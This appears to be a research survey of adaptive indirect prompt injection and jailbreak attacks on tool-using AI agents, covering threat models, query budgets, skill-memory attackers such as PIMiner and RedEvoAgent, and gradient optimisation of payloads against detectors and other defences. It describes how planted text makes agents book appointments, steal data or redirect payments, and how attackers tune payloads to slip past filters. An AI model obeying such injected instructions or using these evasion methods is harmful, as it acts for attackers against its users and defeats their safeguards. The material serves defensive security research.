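# Adaptive attacks on tool-using AI agents that learn from repeated queries to the target

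## What is an adaptive attack on a tool-using agent?

An AI agent is a program that pairs a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with tools for tasks such as reading email, browsing the web, paying bills or editing files. It carries out requests with little supervision and reads much text that its user did not write. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker inserts instructions into that text so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user. The inserted text is called the payload. A static attack uses a payload fixed in advance. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the payload based on the agent's behaviour or the defence in use, usually by running the agent many times and learning from each result.

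Static and adaptive tests can produce very different results for the same agent. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model produce content it should refuse). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. This result does not show how much of the increase came from repeated runs, and an attacker outside the laboratory may get only one run.

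### The agent loop and its weak point

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that nearly all tool-using agents share. The user states a request in ordinary language. The model reasons about it and issues a tool call, a structured command with arguments, such as a search of the inbox for a given sender. The runtime, the software around the model, executes the call and returns the result as text. The model reads this text along with everything before it and chooses its next action. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. The record of a run, including its tool calls, their results and any visible reasoning, is called the trajectory.

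An agent's weak point is where tool results enter the model's input. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that an LLM operates directly on text and has no formal way to tell instructions from data. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) writes the model's input as a triple ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩ of the developer's system prompt *s*, the user's message *u* and the data *d* that tools return. A well-behaved model follows *s* and *u* but doesn't follow instructions in *d*. However, the model receives all three as one stream of text, and a sentence in *d* can look exactly like a sentence in *u*.

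*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the attacker only has to write a review. A user asks an agent whether a dentist has good reviews. The agent calls a tool that fetches them, and the attacker's review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent's next action is a call to the booking tool, and fails if the agent just reports what the reviews contain.

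Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker with no access to the system could steer it through material it was likely to retrieve. Invisible text on a web page affected Microsoft's Bing Chat when the user had the page open. They also described attacks delivered by email and through public code repositories, and compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code.

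### Who controls what

In the usual threat model, the user is honest and nobody has tampered with the model, the runtime or any defence the operator has installed. The attacker can write to one source that the agent will read, such as a hotel review or an incoming email. Ma and colleagues also require stealth, so the attacker inserts a payload but leaves the surrounding text alone, since heavy editing would arouse suspicion. The attacker aims to make the agent either call a tool the user never asked for or call a legitimate tool with the attacker's arguments, so that a payment the user did request goes to a different account. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also lets the attacker add tools to the agent's toolkit, for instance through a third-party platform that distributes them.

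Researchers disagree more over what the attacker knows. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker white-box access, meaning access to the weights and internal values of both the agent and its defence. The other works below assume a black-box attacker, who has neither at the moment of attack. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attacker most, allowing a single run of the agent with no feedback.

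| Work | Does the attacker know the user's request? | What does the attacker learn from running the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues (2025) | Yes | Outputs, probabilities and gradients |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Yes | Success or failure, and a transcript without hidden reasoning |
| Ma and colleagues | No | The number of successes over a set of runs |
| Hou and colleagues, at test time | Yes | Nothing |

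These choices affect every resulting success rate. Damianakis and Psounis call their threat model deliberately permissive because a real attacker rarely knows the deployment and risks being caught with every failed attempt. Their figures therefore show which weaknesses remain in a model and do not estimate how often attacks succeed in practice.

### The attacker's objective

Write *τ* for the trajectory of a run and *a\** for the action the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the payload *p* that makes this action most likely to appear in the run:

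$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\ \Pr\left[\,a^{*} \in \tau \mid p\,\right]$$

The probability is taken over everything the attacker does not fix, which can include the user's request, the results of other tools and the randomness in the model's choice of words. Zhang and colleagues state the same goal as an expected value. They average an indicator, which equals 1 when the agent performs the malicious action and 0 otherwise, over users' requests.

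A white-box attacker can get some way towards this by calculation. Zhan and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, attach a string *S* to the malicious instruction and search for the *S* that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_M(\text{target} \mid \text{user request, instruction} \oplus S)$$

where *P<sub>M</sub>* is the model's own probability, ⊕ joins two pieces of text, and "target" is the opening of a reply that would lead to a call to the attacker's tool. Gradients of this loss help the attacker choose which words to swap. Even so, the loss is only a stand-in for the real objective. Against an agent whose makers had fine-tuned it to resist injections, the optimised strings produced the desired opening at a fairly high rate, yet the attack itself succeeded less often than that rate would suggest.

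The black-box attacker has no such formula. Whether *a\** appears depends on the model, the defence and a chain of tool results, and the attacker cannot see any of the relevant probabilities. The attacker can only insert *p*, run the agent and check whether *a\** appears. One such complete run is a target query, and the agent under attack, together with its tools and defences, is the target agent. If a payload's true success probability is *s*, the share of successes in *n* independent queries estimates *s* with a standard error of √(*s*(1−*s*)/*n*). Attackers can run only a small number of queries, so the estimate is crude. A payload that works one time in ten will fail in all of ten runs about 35 per cent of the time, and the attacker may discard it.

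Ma and colleagues respond to this noise by scoring each payload over a set of user requests that all lead the agent to the same source. The score is the number of requests on which the attack succeeds:

$$S_C(p) = \sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\left[\,a^{*} \text{ occurs in case } c \mid p\,\right]$$

A count of successes ranks payloads by how reliably they work, whereas a single success could be luck. A real attacker might also be able to observe this count. For example, someone who redirects payments to their own account can count the payments that arrive, though not the attempts that failed.

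Repeated queries give the attacker both information for improving the payload and more chances to succeed, and these two effects are easy to confuse. A fixed payload that succeeds in 5 per cent of runs will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 40 per cent of the time, without any learning. The usual measure, the attack success rate (ASR), is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, and many studies count a case as broken after one success in several tries. An ASR therefore means little without its query budget, the number of target queries allowed per goal. Damianakis and Psounis accordingly report ASR as a function of that budget.

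### From chat models to agents

The loop behind most black-box attacks came from work on chat models. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which uses one LLM to attack another. The attacker model proposes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge, which is a language model or classifier, decides whether the response counts as a jailbreak. If it does not, the prompt, response and score go back to the attacker model, which writes a new prompt. The attacker model keeps the full history of the exchange, while the target receives each prompt in a new conversation.

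PAIR needed far fewer queries than its predecessors. Against a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, it succeeded on 48 per cent of goals, with an average of 23.7 queries per success. The gradient-based method GCG used about 256,000 queries per goal on open models, the only ones it could run on. PAIR failed completely against Claude 2. Chao and colleagues divided the 90 permitted queries among thirty separate conversations of at most three rounds each. Most queries could therefore go to opening prompts and first revisions, and no prompt could build on more than two earlier rounds.

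*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's single chain of prompts into a tree. In each round of the method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), the attacker model writes several variants of a prompt. Before any reach the target, a second LLM, the evaluator, discards those that look unlikely to work. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers, and the best prompts go forward to the next round. With GPT-4-Turbo as the target, removing branching cut TAP's success rate from 84 to 48 per cent. Without pruning, TAP came within 12 per cent of the full method's success rate but needed nearly twice as many queries. An evaluator on the attacker's side could therefore replace a large share of the queries to the target, at least on the models of that time.

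In the agent version of this loop, the attacker proposes an attack, injects it, observes the result, and revises the attack. This approach comes directly from PAIR. Ma and colleagues place their own method in the PAIR family, and *Conartist* (2026) keeps a refinement step based on PAIR when it adapts the web-agent attack *MUZZLE* (2026) to new benchmarks. It allows three attack attempts per case and considers at most three places to inject.

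Success is easier to judge when the target acts through tools, because a short program can check whether the agent has, for example, sent an email. Whether a chat response is harmful is partly a matter of opinion, and the classifier that Chao and colleagues chose as their judge missed 47 per cent of the jailbreaks that human annotators had identified. Debenedetti and colleagues add that a payload good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack an LLM judge, which is another reason to use a program instead.

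On the other hand, someone who plants text in a web page can't see how the agent that reads it responds. A person jailbreaking a chatbot reads every response, and PAIR depends on feeding each response back into the attack. In published attacks on agents, researchers either assume the attacker has this feedback or get it by running the agent in a laboratory. The attacker also controls less of the input, because the agent reads the payload alongside a request and other data that someone else wrote. Zhan and colleagues found that one genetic search method that worked for jailbreaks performed poorly against agents, and suspected that the much longer input was the cause.

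The attacker's goal may also require several actions. In the *InjecAgent* tests of data theft, an agent built on GPT-4 retrieved the private data in 32.7 per cent of valid cases and sent it out in 97.7 per cent of those. A trajectory would show the attacker which step failed, unlike a bare report of failure. Every attempt requires a full run of the agent instead of one reply, which is why Damianakis and Psounis cap the number of attempts.

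### Adapting during the attack and before it

An attacker can adapt at test time, against the target agent itself, or beforehand, on other agents, tools or tasks. PAIR and TAP adapt at test time. Among attackers that adapt beforehand, some fine-tune an attacker model by reinforcement learning, while SAVOR, a method from Hou and colleagues, distils lessons from earlier attacks into a strategy memory, a store of general guidance. The test-time query budget excludes this earlier work, so an attack that needs one target query may have required many earlier runs elsewhere.

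The word "adaptive" has two meanings here. Zhan and colleagues call an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it after full disclosure of the defence. Ma and colleagues use the term for an attacker who adapts to observed outcomes and need not know which defence is running. An attacker of the first kind who owns a copy of the system could do all the work on that copy, while the second kind has to query the target or something that resembles it.

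The related-work section of SAVOR (Hou et al., August 2026) sorts attacks on tool-using agents into three families. In skill learning, the attacker learns from its own attempts and applies that experience to new goals. *RedAgent* (2024), for example, keeps strategies, past successes and self-criticism in a "skill memory". In defence-aware optimisation, the attacker searches for a payload that defeats a specific defence, as Zhan and colleagues did for eight defences. In outcome- or trajectory-driven reinjection, the attacker observes what one payload did, then inserts a revised one. *IterInject* (2026) uses diagnostic feedback for this, and *MUZZLE* uses the agent's recorded behaviour.

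Hou and colleagues write that all three families depend on repeated feedback from the target agent. This is broadly right, but the cases differ. *RedAgent* began as an attack on chat models, and the feedback in the defence-aware work is largely gradients, which an outside attacker could not obtain from a closed system. The families also overlap, since the optimiser in *AutoDojo* uses success counts to estimate what kind of defence the target has. The grouping is useful enough as long as "feedback" is not taken to mean the same thing in every case.

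### Benchmarks and defences

Three benchmarks supply most of the test cases. AgentDojo runs agents in four simulated settings: office work, Slack, travel and banking. Its first version combined 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases, and it had over 900 by the time of *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The tools change a live environment, and fixed programs then check its state to determine whether the attack succeeded.

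InjecAgent pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, 30 for direct harm and 32 for data theft, to make 1,054 test cases. It gives the agent a prepared tool result that contains the attacker's instruction and scores only the agent's next one or two steps.

Agent Security Bench covers ten scenarios, each with its own agent, and more than 400 tools. It includes indirect injection as well as attacks on the agent's memory and system prompt. Its tools return predefined outputs, and Hou and colleagues warn that its released code inflates attack success by forcing the attacker's tool into every stage of the workflow.

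All three supply fixed payloads, which an adaptive attacker replaces with its own. Debenedetti and colleagues allowed for this by designing AgentDojo as a framework to which others could add attacks and defences. The same attack can look stronger or weaker depending on the benchmark. A payload that InjecAgent delivers straight to the model might never reach it in AgentDojo if the agent fails to open the email containing it.

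Ma and colleagues divide the defences into three classes by where each intervenes in the agent loop. Prompt-level defences leave tool results as they are and help the model tell instructions from data, for example by marking untrusted passages or repeating the user's request after them. Filter-based defences screen tool results with a classifier or a second LLM and remove or flag anything that looks like an injection. System-level defences restrict what the agent may do, for example by allowing only tool calls that follow from the user's request or by keeping untrusted content away from consequential actions. The boundaries between classes are a little arbitrary. Ma and colleagues count models trained to ignore instructions in data as system-level, whereas Zhan and colleagues put defences that retrain the model in a separate class.

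Each class of defence presents the adaptive attacker with a different problem. Prompt-level and filter-based defences respond to the surface form of the text, which the attacker changes by repeatedly proposing and revising attacks. A system-level defence does not have to recognise the payload, but it needs a clear statement of what the agent should be doing. It has one when a user asks the agent to pay a named bill, but not when the user asks it to do whatever an email requires, because the email's author then decides what the agent should do.

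## How does an attacker build up skills from its own attempts?

An attacker can use the result of a target query to revise the payload for the current case, or to record a lesson that changes how it attacks later cases. PAIR and TAP only revise, and they discard each case's history when it ends. Skill-learning attackers do both, and keep their lessons in a strategy memory. *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate a computer, lists the two uses as separate properties when it compares earlier methods. An attack has "adaptive search" if it refines a payload from the target's responses, and "cross-task memory" if it carries knowledge from those responses over to other tasks.

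Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, put both uses into one expression. Slightly simplified, the payload at attempt *j* on case *x* is

$$p_j = \text{Attacker}\left(x,\ S,\ E,\ H_j\right)$$

where *S* is a library of strategies from earlier datasets and targets, *E* is a summary of recent cases against the present target, and *H<sub>j</sub>* is the record of the attempts already made on this case. On the first attempt *H*<sub>1</sub> is empty, so any advantage over the same attacker model without a memory must come from *S* or *E*. A success rate after ten queries mixes all three, and can't show by itself what the memory contributed.

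### Profile, plan, attack, reflect

*RedAgent*, a jailbreaking system for chat applications, is an early example of an attacker that builds up skills from its own attempts. Hou and colleagues later adapted it to indirect prompt injection and used it as a baseline for SAVOR.

First, a language model called the profile constructor questions the target application until it has identified the application's purpose and tools. It then writes a harmful goal to suit the application, such as getting a programming assistant to produce malicious code.

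A planner then reads the skill memory, which has a long-term and a short-term part. The long-term part holds a catalogue of jailbreak strategies, which the developers collected from technical reports and prompts circulating online. It also holds past successes, each labelled with its harm category, question, prompt, strategy and score. The short-term part holds the last few attempts and comments on them. The planner uses both parts to choose a strategy and write guidance for a third model, the attacker, which writes and sends the prompt.

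RedAgent's evaluator scores the reply from 1 to 5 and notes the target's apparent intention, how confident the reply sounds and which safety mechanism seems to have come into play. These notes go into the short-term memory. If the attack worked, the evaluator also records the features that seem to have made it work in the long-term memory, where the planner can find them when a similar goal comes up. If the attack failed, the planner can correct a drift away from the goal, switch strategy, reword the prompt or resend it unchanged. It resends the prompt when the strategy has worked several times before and the failure looks like chance, so some of RedAgent's queries are simply retries that involve no learning.

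The results are now mainly of historical interest. Against six models of the time, RedAgent's success rate on 50 harmful goals ranged from 74 per cent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 100 per cent. It needed 2.7 queries per success against Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 9.5 against Claude, so the "five queries" in the abstract is a rough average. PAIR, with the same attacker model, succeeded on 38 to 94 per cent of goals and needed 6.7 to 19.7 queries per success. The paper gives the limit per goal as 40 queries in one place and 60 in another.

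RedAgent also succeeded against 60 popular custom applications on OpenAI's marketplace, with 1.2 to 2.6 queries per success depending on the category. A later, retitled version of *RedAgent* reports 600 vulnerabilities in 60 such applications, at two queries per vulnerability. These figures are not comparable with those for the six models, where the goals came from a fixed list, because RedAgent wrote a goal to fit each application. A goal that resembles the application's ordinary work is probably easier to reach.

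One experiment varied the size of *RedAgent*'s long-term memory, with GPT-3.5 as the target. With no stored entries, RedAgent succeeded on 60 per cent of goals, about as often as PAIR. Its success rate rose to 92 per cent with room for 25 entries but fell back to 72 per cent with room for 50. Queries per success fell from 6.05 with no entries to 3.53 with room for 50, though this average seems to cover only the goals the attacker achieved, so it can improve simply because the attacker fails on the hard ones. RedAgent passes every entry to the planner as text, so the success rate may have dropped at 50 because redundant entries obscured useful ones. The entries' labels also don't record which model a strategy worked on, which makes it harder to reuse the strategy on a different target.

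### What to store and how to find it again

PIMiner, the system in *Agent Against Agent*, deals with both weaknesses, and its targets are tool-using agents under indirect injection. Its library starts with no strategies at all, only a template that fixes how a strategy file should look. Each file then describes one strategy under several headings:

- The scope lists the target models on which the strategy has worked, those on which it probably would, and those where no run has shown that it transfers, with references to the runs. It also describes the kinds of task and tool output that suit the strategy.
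- The mechanism explains what makes the attack work and how it differs from similar strategies in the library.
- A general template sets out the steps in the abstract, and worked examples record each confirmed success.
- The failure conditions record where the strategy has not worked and, where possible, point to a run that demonstrates it.

A separate model, the router, picks three files from the library for each case. It reads only the files' scope sections and examples, and compares them with the target model, the user's request, the attacker's goal and the place where the payload will appear. If none fits, the router can pick the blank template, and the attacker model then starts from scratch. The attacker model receives the chosen files in full and has ten attempts. Wang and colleagues found that leaving out most of the library in this way shortened the attacker model's input by 43 per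 cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker model and by 61 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The success rate fell by 1.2 per cent with Haiku and rose by 7.5 per cent with Sonnet.

After a round of training cases, a model called the digester revises the library. It sorts successes by mechanism, ignoring differences in wording or setting. If an existing file already covers a success, the digester adds it to that file as an example. If the mechanism is familiar but the setting is new, it widens the file's scope. It creates a new file only for an unfamiliar mechanism. When a strategy fails on cases where, according to its file, it should have worked, the digester narrows the scope and records the condition, so even a round with no successes changes the library.

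The attacker trained against four target models on two benchmarks, with 20 cases for each pairing of model and benchmark and at most ten attempts per case. This required at most 1,600 target queries, while attackers trained by reinforcement learning often need tens of thousands. Wang and colleagues estimate that the target queries cost about $20 and the attacker's own models about $127 more at ordinary prices.

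The finished library held seven strategies in ten files. Two of the strategies accounted for about 80 per cent of the recorded successes, and another had worked only against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some lessons therefore seem to apply across models, while others reflect a weakness in one model.

In tests with ten queries per case, PIMiner succeeded on 86.7 per cent of AgentDojo cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3 per cent against GPT-5.1 and 40.0 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4.5. On IPIArena, a benchmark that mixes tool use, coding and browsing, its success rates were 76.2, 61.9 and 42.9 per cent. Against Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded in one case out of 30 on AgentDojo and one out of 21 on IPIArena. The test sets are small, so a single case moves the rate by three to five percentage points. The agents also ran without filters or other separate defences, so the results measure only the models'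 own resistance.

PIMiner also beat the older search methods by a wide margin. On 30 InjecAgent cases, it succeeded every time against three small OpenAI models, while TAP's success rates ranged from 8 to 54 per cent. The memory may not explain the whole gap, because PIMiner used Claude Opus 4.7 as its attacker model, and Wang and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from an earlier paper. Their ablation is better evidence of the memory's effect because it keeps the attacker model fixed. Against four targets not used in training, adding the library and the summary of recent cases raised the average success rate by 19.8 per cent with Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and 17.8 per cent with Sonnet 4.6. Giving the library to plain PAIR, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker, raised its success rate against GPT-4o mini from 14 to 52 per cent. All these figures are for a limit of ten queries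 per case.

### From five failures to a better first attempt

In an invented example, an attacker tests payloads in hotel reviews that a travel assistant reads, using a laboratory copy where the trajectories are visible. Five runs fail, even though the attacker tries a different tone each time. The attacker then sees from the trajectories that the review tool returns only the first 200 characters of each review, and that the important part of the payload always came later. The attacker stores the lesson that when a tool shortens text, the payload must fit within the part that remains. The next case involves a shopping assistant whose tool also shortens product reviews. Because of the stored lesson, the attacker starts with a payload short enough for the agent to see in full, instead of wasting a query on another long one.

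The five outcomes alone could not have supported this lesson, because a payload that sometimes works can easily fail five times in a row. The attacker found the cause only by looking at the trajectory. Even then, it could have drawn the wrong rule, for example that short payloads work better everywhere, and applied it to tools that return text in full.

Suppose the lesson raises the chance of success on the shopping case from 5 to 25 per cent per query. An attacker with ten independent queries would succeed at least once about 40 per cent of the time without the lesson and 94 per cent with it. Repeating the old payload ten times is therefore more likely to succeed than making one query with the lesson, which has a 25 per cent chance.

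### When to keep a revised skill

An attacker that records every apparent lesson will store some false ones. *RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by testing each revision on cases that were not used to write it. It is a jailbreaking method that sends disguised harmful requests directly to coding agents. Its targets are tool-using agents built from three models, each running inside Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

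RedEvoAgent's memory is a single document, called the attack skill, in the attacker model's system prompt. The attacker has a toolbox of seven jailbreaking techniques, and the skill contains advice on which to try and in what order. In each case, the attacker can take up to 20 steps. At each step, it either applies a technique to the prompt or sends the prompt to the target.

To write the skill, the system first tries every technique separately on the training cases and ranks them. It then runs the full attacker on the same cases and credits each success to the technique applied just before it. Without this rule, a technique that the attacker model happens to favour would appear in many successful runs and collect credit for work that another technique did. A stronger model reads the runs in small batches and proposes a limited number of edits. The revised skill *ŝ* replaces the current skill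 *s\** only if

$$J_{\text{val}}(\hat{s}) > J_{\text{val}}(s^{*})$$

where *J*<sub>val</sub> is the average score on a separate validation set. Otherwise the old skill stays, and the system keeps the rejected version on record so that later revisions can avoid the same mistake. This goes on for up to four rounds, and a third set of cases then measures the final skill.

On Agent Security Bench, with 80 training, 40 validation and 280 test cases, the skill raised the success rate against MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code from 77.5 to 93.2 per cent and cut the average number of techniques applied per case from 3.0 to 1.8. The undisguised harmful request already succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time, so the skill accounts for a modest part of the total. The gain was larger against DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. The average harm score, the share of a task's checks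 that the agent met, rose from 34.3 to 74.3 per cent. The undisguised request scored 47.7 per cent, more than the attacker without a skill.

In the ablation by Zhang and colleagues, a skill that used the ranking of techniques but no full runs reached 85.0 per cent on the MiniMax test. One that used the full runs without the ranking reached only 76.9 per cent, no better than having no skill. This suggests that lessons from the runs helped only when the system already had a direct measurement of each technique. That measurement required 560 attacks, with each of seven techniques tried on 80 cases.

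Validation also failed once, on AgentHarm with MiniMax-M2.5. The fourth revision raised the validation score from 18.5 to 28.1, so the system accepted it, but the test score fell from 28.8 to 20.8. The validation set had 20 cases, so each case could move the average by up to five points, and two lucky cases could account for the whole improvement. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the new skill repeated two techniques instead of trying many, and they suggest a more varied validation set. A larger set would also help, but each revision would then need more queries to the target.

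*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attacks chat models and applies a much less demanding test before keeping a new skill. The system uses three kinds of skill. Rewrite skills disguise a harmful request, failure-analysis skills look for patterns among the requests that did not get through, and evolution skills use that diagnosis to refine a rewrite skill, combine several or invent a new one. The system adds a new rewrite skill to its library if it works on at least one request that the other skills failed on, and it runs this test on the same failed requests that prompted the revision. If a useless skill had a 1 per cent chance of success on each of 100 such requests, it would pass about 63 per cent of the time.

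The system starts with 16 rewrite skills and tries up to ten of them on each request. It orders them by a score that combines past results with a bonus for skills it has rarely tried:

$$\text{score}_{j,r} = \bar{z}_{j,r} + 0.45\sqrt{\frac{\log N_r}{n_{j,r}}}$$

Here *z̄<sub>j,r</sub>* is the average rating of skill *j* on harm category *r*, *n<sub>j,r</sub>* is the number of times the system has tried that skill there, and *N<sub>r</sub>* is the number of attempts in that category with any skill. Choosing skills this way, instead of trying the same skills in random order, raised average success across eight models from 63.9 to 72.0 per cent on AdvBench and from 60.7 to 68.1 per cent on HarmBench, two standard lists of harmful requests. The average number of queries on AdvBench fell from 5.98 to 4.14. Only the order differed, so the gain is due to feedback from earlier attempts.

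Across five models, the evolved skills raised success from 56.7 to 74.2 per cent on AdvBench and from 54.5 to 67.9 per cent on HarmBench, but part of the increase may come from extra queries. This second stage allowed up to 20 more queries on every unsolved request, and Wen and colleagues did not give the original skills the same allowance.

### What a frozen memory achieves on its first attempt

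Hou and colleagues claim that skill learning needs repeated feedback, and this certainly holds while the attacker is building its memory. To find out whether the attacker still needs feedback afterwards, an experimenter would freeze the memory, allow one query on each new case and compare the result with that of the same attacker model without the memory. The four systems meet some of these conditions more closely than others.

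| Work | Target | Budget per case at test | Memory at test | Success on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RedAgent* | Chat models and applications | 40 or 60 queries | Still growing | No figure |
| Wang and colleagues | Tool-using agents, by injection | 10 queries | Library frozen, summary of recent cases growing | 28.6% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Coding agents, by direct request | 20 steps | Frozen | No figure |
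| Wen and colleagues, transfer test | Chat models | 1 query | Frozen | 36.2% on the models used for learning, 40.6% and 25.6% on two others |

PIMiner provides the closest result for indirect injection. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 21 IPIArena cases, it succeeded on the first attempt in six (28.6 per cent) and within ten attempts in nine (42.9 per cent). The six first-attempt successes needed no feedback from the case itself. In a public competition on the same benchmark, human attackers had an average first-attempt success rate of 1.0 per cent.

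The 28.6 per cent overstates what a frozen memory alone would achieve, for two reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four models PIMiner had used to build its library, so the library already contained lessons about it. And although the digester was no longer running during testing, the summary of recent cases kept growing, so later test cases benefited from payloads that had worked on earlier ones. An attacker who can't observe any results would have no such summary. The ablation removes the summary and uses unfamiliar targets, but it measures success after ten attempts.

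Wen and colleagues did freeze the memory. They picked the seven evolved skills that had solved the most difficult requests, used each to write one prompt per new request, and sent that prompt unchanged to three models. On unused requests from the original benchmarks, the skills succeeded 36.2 per cent of the time on the models they had evolved against. They reached 40.6 per cent on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 25.6 per cent on GLM 5.2, neither of which was used in the learning. On a separate benchmark, the corresponding averages were 29.1, 35.3 and 20.3 per cent. Individual results varied widely, and one skill fell from 44.4 per cent on its original target to zero on GLM 5.2.

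The success of these skills seems to be due to more than luck. Against GPT-5.4 on AdvBench, the original library succeeded on 13.9 per cent of requests after ten queries each. Three skills that evolved against GPT-5.4 succeeded on 23.6, 44.4 and 46.5 per cent of the unused AdvBench requests with a single query. The comparison is rough because the two sets of requests differ, but the gap is wide even though the evolved skills used fewer queries. However, all the targets were chat models that received the attacker's prompt directly. A payload inside a tool result has to compete with the user's own request, so a skill that works in conversation may not work there.

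An attacker therefore needs repeated queries mostly while it is learning, and not all of those queries have to go to the eventual target. PIMiner's library helped against four models it had never attacked. A RedEvoAgent skill that evolved on Claude Code raised success on Codex from 80.8 to 90.5 per cent, close to the 92.8 per cent of a skill that evolved on Codex itself. But none of the four papers measures how well an attacker with a fully frozen memory does on its first attempt at indirect injection against an unfamiliar tool-using agent, which is the setting Hou and colleagues designed SAVOR for.

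## How is a payload optimised against a particular defence?

An attacker can study how a single defence works and search for a payload that gets past it, rather than look for lessons that carry over between targets, as skill-learning attackers do. In 2025, Zhan and colleagues optimised payloads against eight defences against indirect prompt injection, and report success rates above 50 per cent for each. Their method calculates a payload from the weights of the models involved. Most later attacks only observe the defended agent's behaviour, so they rely far more on queries to the target.

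### Eight defences on two small agents

Zhan and colleagues built two agents from small open models. One used Vicuna-7B, prompted to write out a thought before each action, and the other used Llama3-8B, fine-tuned to issue tool calls in a fixed format. They tested both agents on 100 cases from InjecAgent, half involving direct harm and half data theft. With no defence, static payloads succeeded in 56 per cent of cases against the Vicuna agent and 9 per cent against the Llama agent.

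The eight defences fall into three classes:

- The detection-based defences are a small fine-tuned classifier, an LLM that answers yes or no, and a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds very improbable.
- The input-level defences are a written warning to ignore instructions in tool results, delimiters around those results, a repeat of the user's request, and paraphrasing.
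- The one model-level defence fine-tunes the agent's own model on attacks that it had resisted.

Zhan and colleagues left out the delimiters and the repeated request for the Llama agent, because its conversation format already kept tool results separate. The averages over the defences show how much changed once the attacker adapted:

| Agent and attack type | Static payload, no defence | Static payload, with a defence | Adaptive payload, with a defence |
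|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, direct harm | 62% | 39% | 90% |
| Vicuna-7B, data theft | 50% | 33% | 68% |
| Llama3-8B, direct harm | 14% | 5% | 87% |
| Llama3-8B, data theft | 4% | 2% | 57% |

The paper gives the undefended Llama agent's data-theft rate as 40 per cent, which looks like a mistake. The agent retrieved the data in 10 per cent of cases and sent it out in 40 per cent of those, so the overall rate is 4 per cent.

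The adaptive payloads did better against defended agents than the static payloads did against undefended ones. Only part of this gain comes from adapting to the defence, because an optimised payload also does better against an agent with no defence. To separate the two effects for two of the defences, Zhan and colleagues optimised strings against the undefended agent and then ran them against the defended one. Against the perplexity filter, these strings succeeded in 24 per cent of cases with Vicuna and 22 per cent with Llama, while strings optimised to pass the filter as well reached 76 and 61 per cent. Against paraphrasing, adapting to the defence raised the success rate from 53 to 79 per cent with Vicuna and from 8 to 54 per cent with Llama. The gain from adapting was between 39 and 52 percentage points in three of the four comparisons. It was 26 points for paraphrasing with Vicuna, where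 ordinary optimisation already succeeded more than half the time.

The results above 50 per cent may also depend on short inputs. Zhan and colleagues also tested the Llama agent on 16 AgentDojo cases. The adaptive attack succeeded in five cases against the LLM-based detector and seven against the written warning, while an optimised string succeeded in nine with no defence. AgentDojo's inputs averaged 3,823 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), nearly four times as many as InjecAgent's. Zhan and colleagues suspect the extra length makes the string harder to optimise.

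### Two losses in one objective

When a defence only changes the prompt or the model, the attacker can keep the loss described earlier, −log *P<sub>M</sub>*(target), and compute it with the defence in place. A detector adds a second condition, because a payload that would steer the agent is useless if the detector blocks it first. Zhan and colleagues therefore minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

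$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}} = -\log P_D(\text{harmless})$$

The attack loss is the one given earlier, and *P<sub>D</sub>*(harmless) is the detector's estimated probability that the tool result is harmless. The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1, and Zhan and colleagues set it to 0.5. The joint loss is then half the negative logarithm of the product of the two probabilities, so a payload has to do reasonably well on both.

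The two terms can conflict. An explicit instruction is a direct way to redirect a model, but it is also what a detector has learned to flag. Milder wording lowers the detection loss, though it may not get the agent to act.

In an invented example, payload A has a 0.9 chance of producing the target opening, and the detector rates it 0.1 likely to be harmless. For payload B, the corresponding figures are 0.5 and 0.6. If the detector blocks anything it rates below 0.5, only B can succeed. With *α* = 0.5, the joint loss is 1.20 for A and 0.60 for B, so the search correctly prefers B. With *α* = 0.8, the losses are 0.54 and 0.66, so the search prefers A, even though the detector always blocks it.

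The attacker can add the attack loss and the detection loss directly only if the agent and the detector split text into the same tokens. The fine-tuned detector used different tokens, so Zhan and colleagues lowered the two losses in alternate steps.

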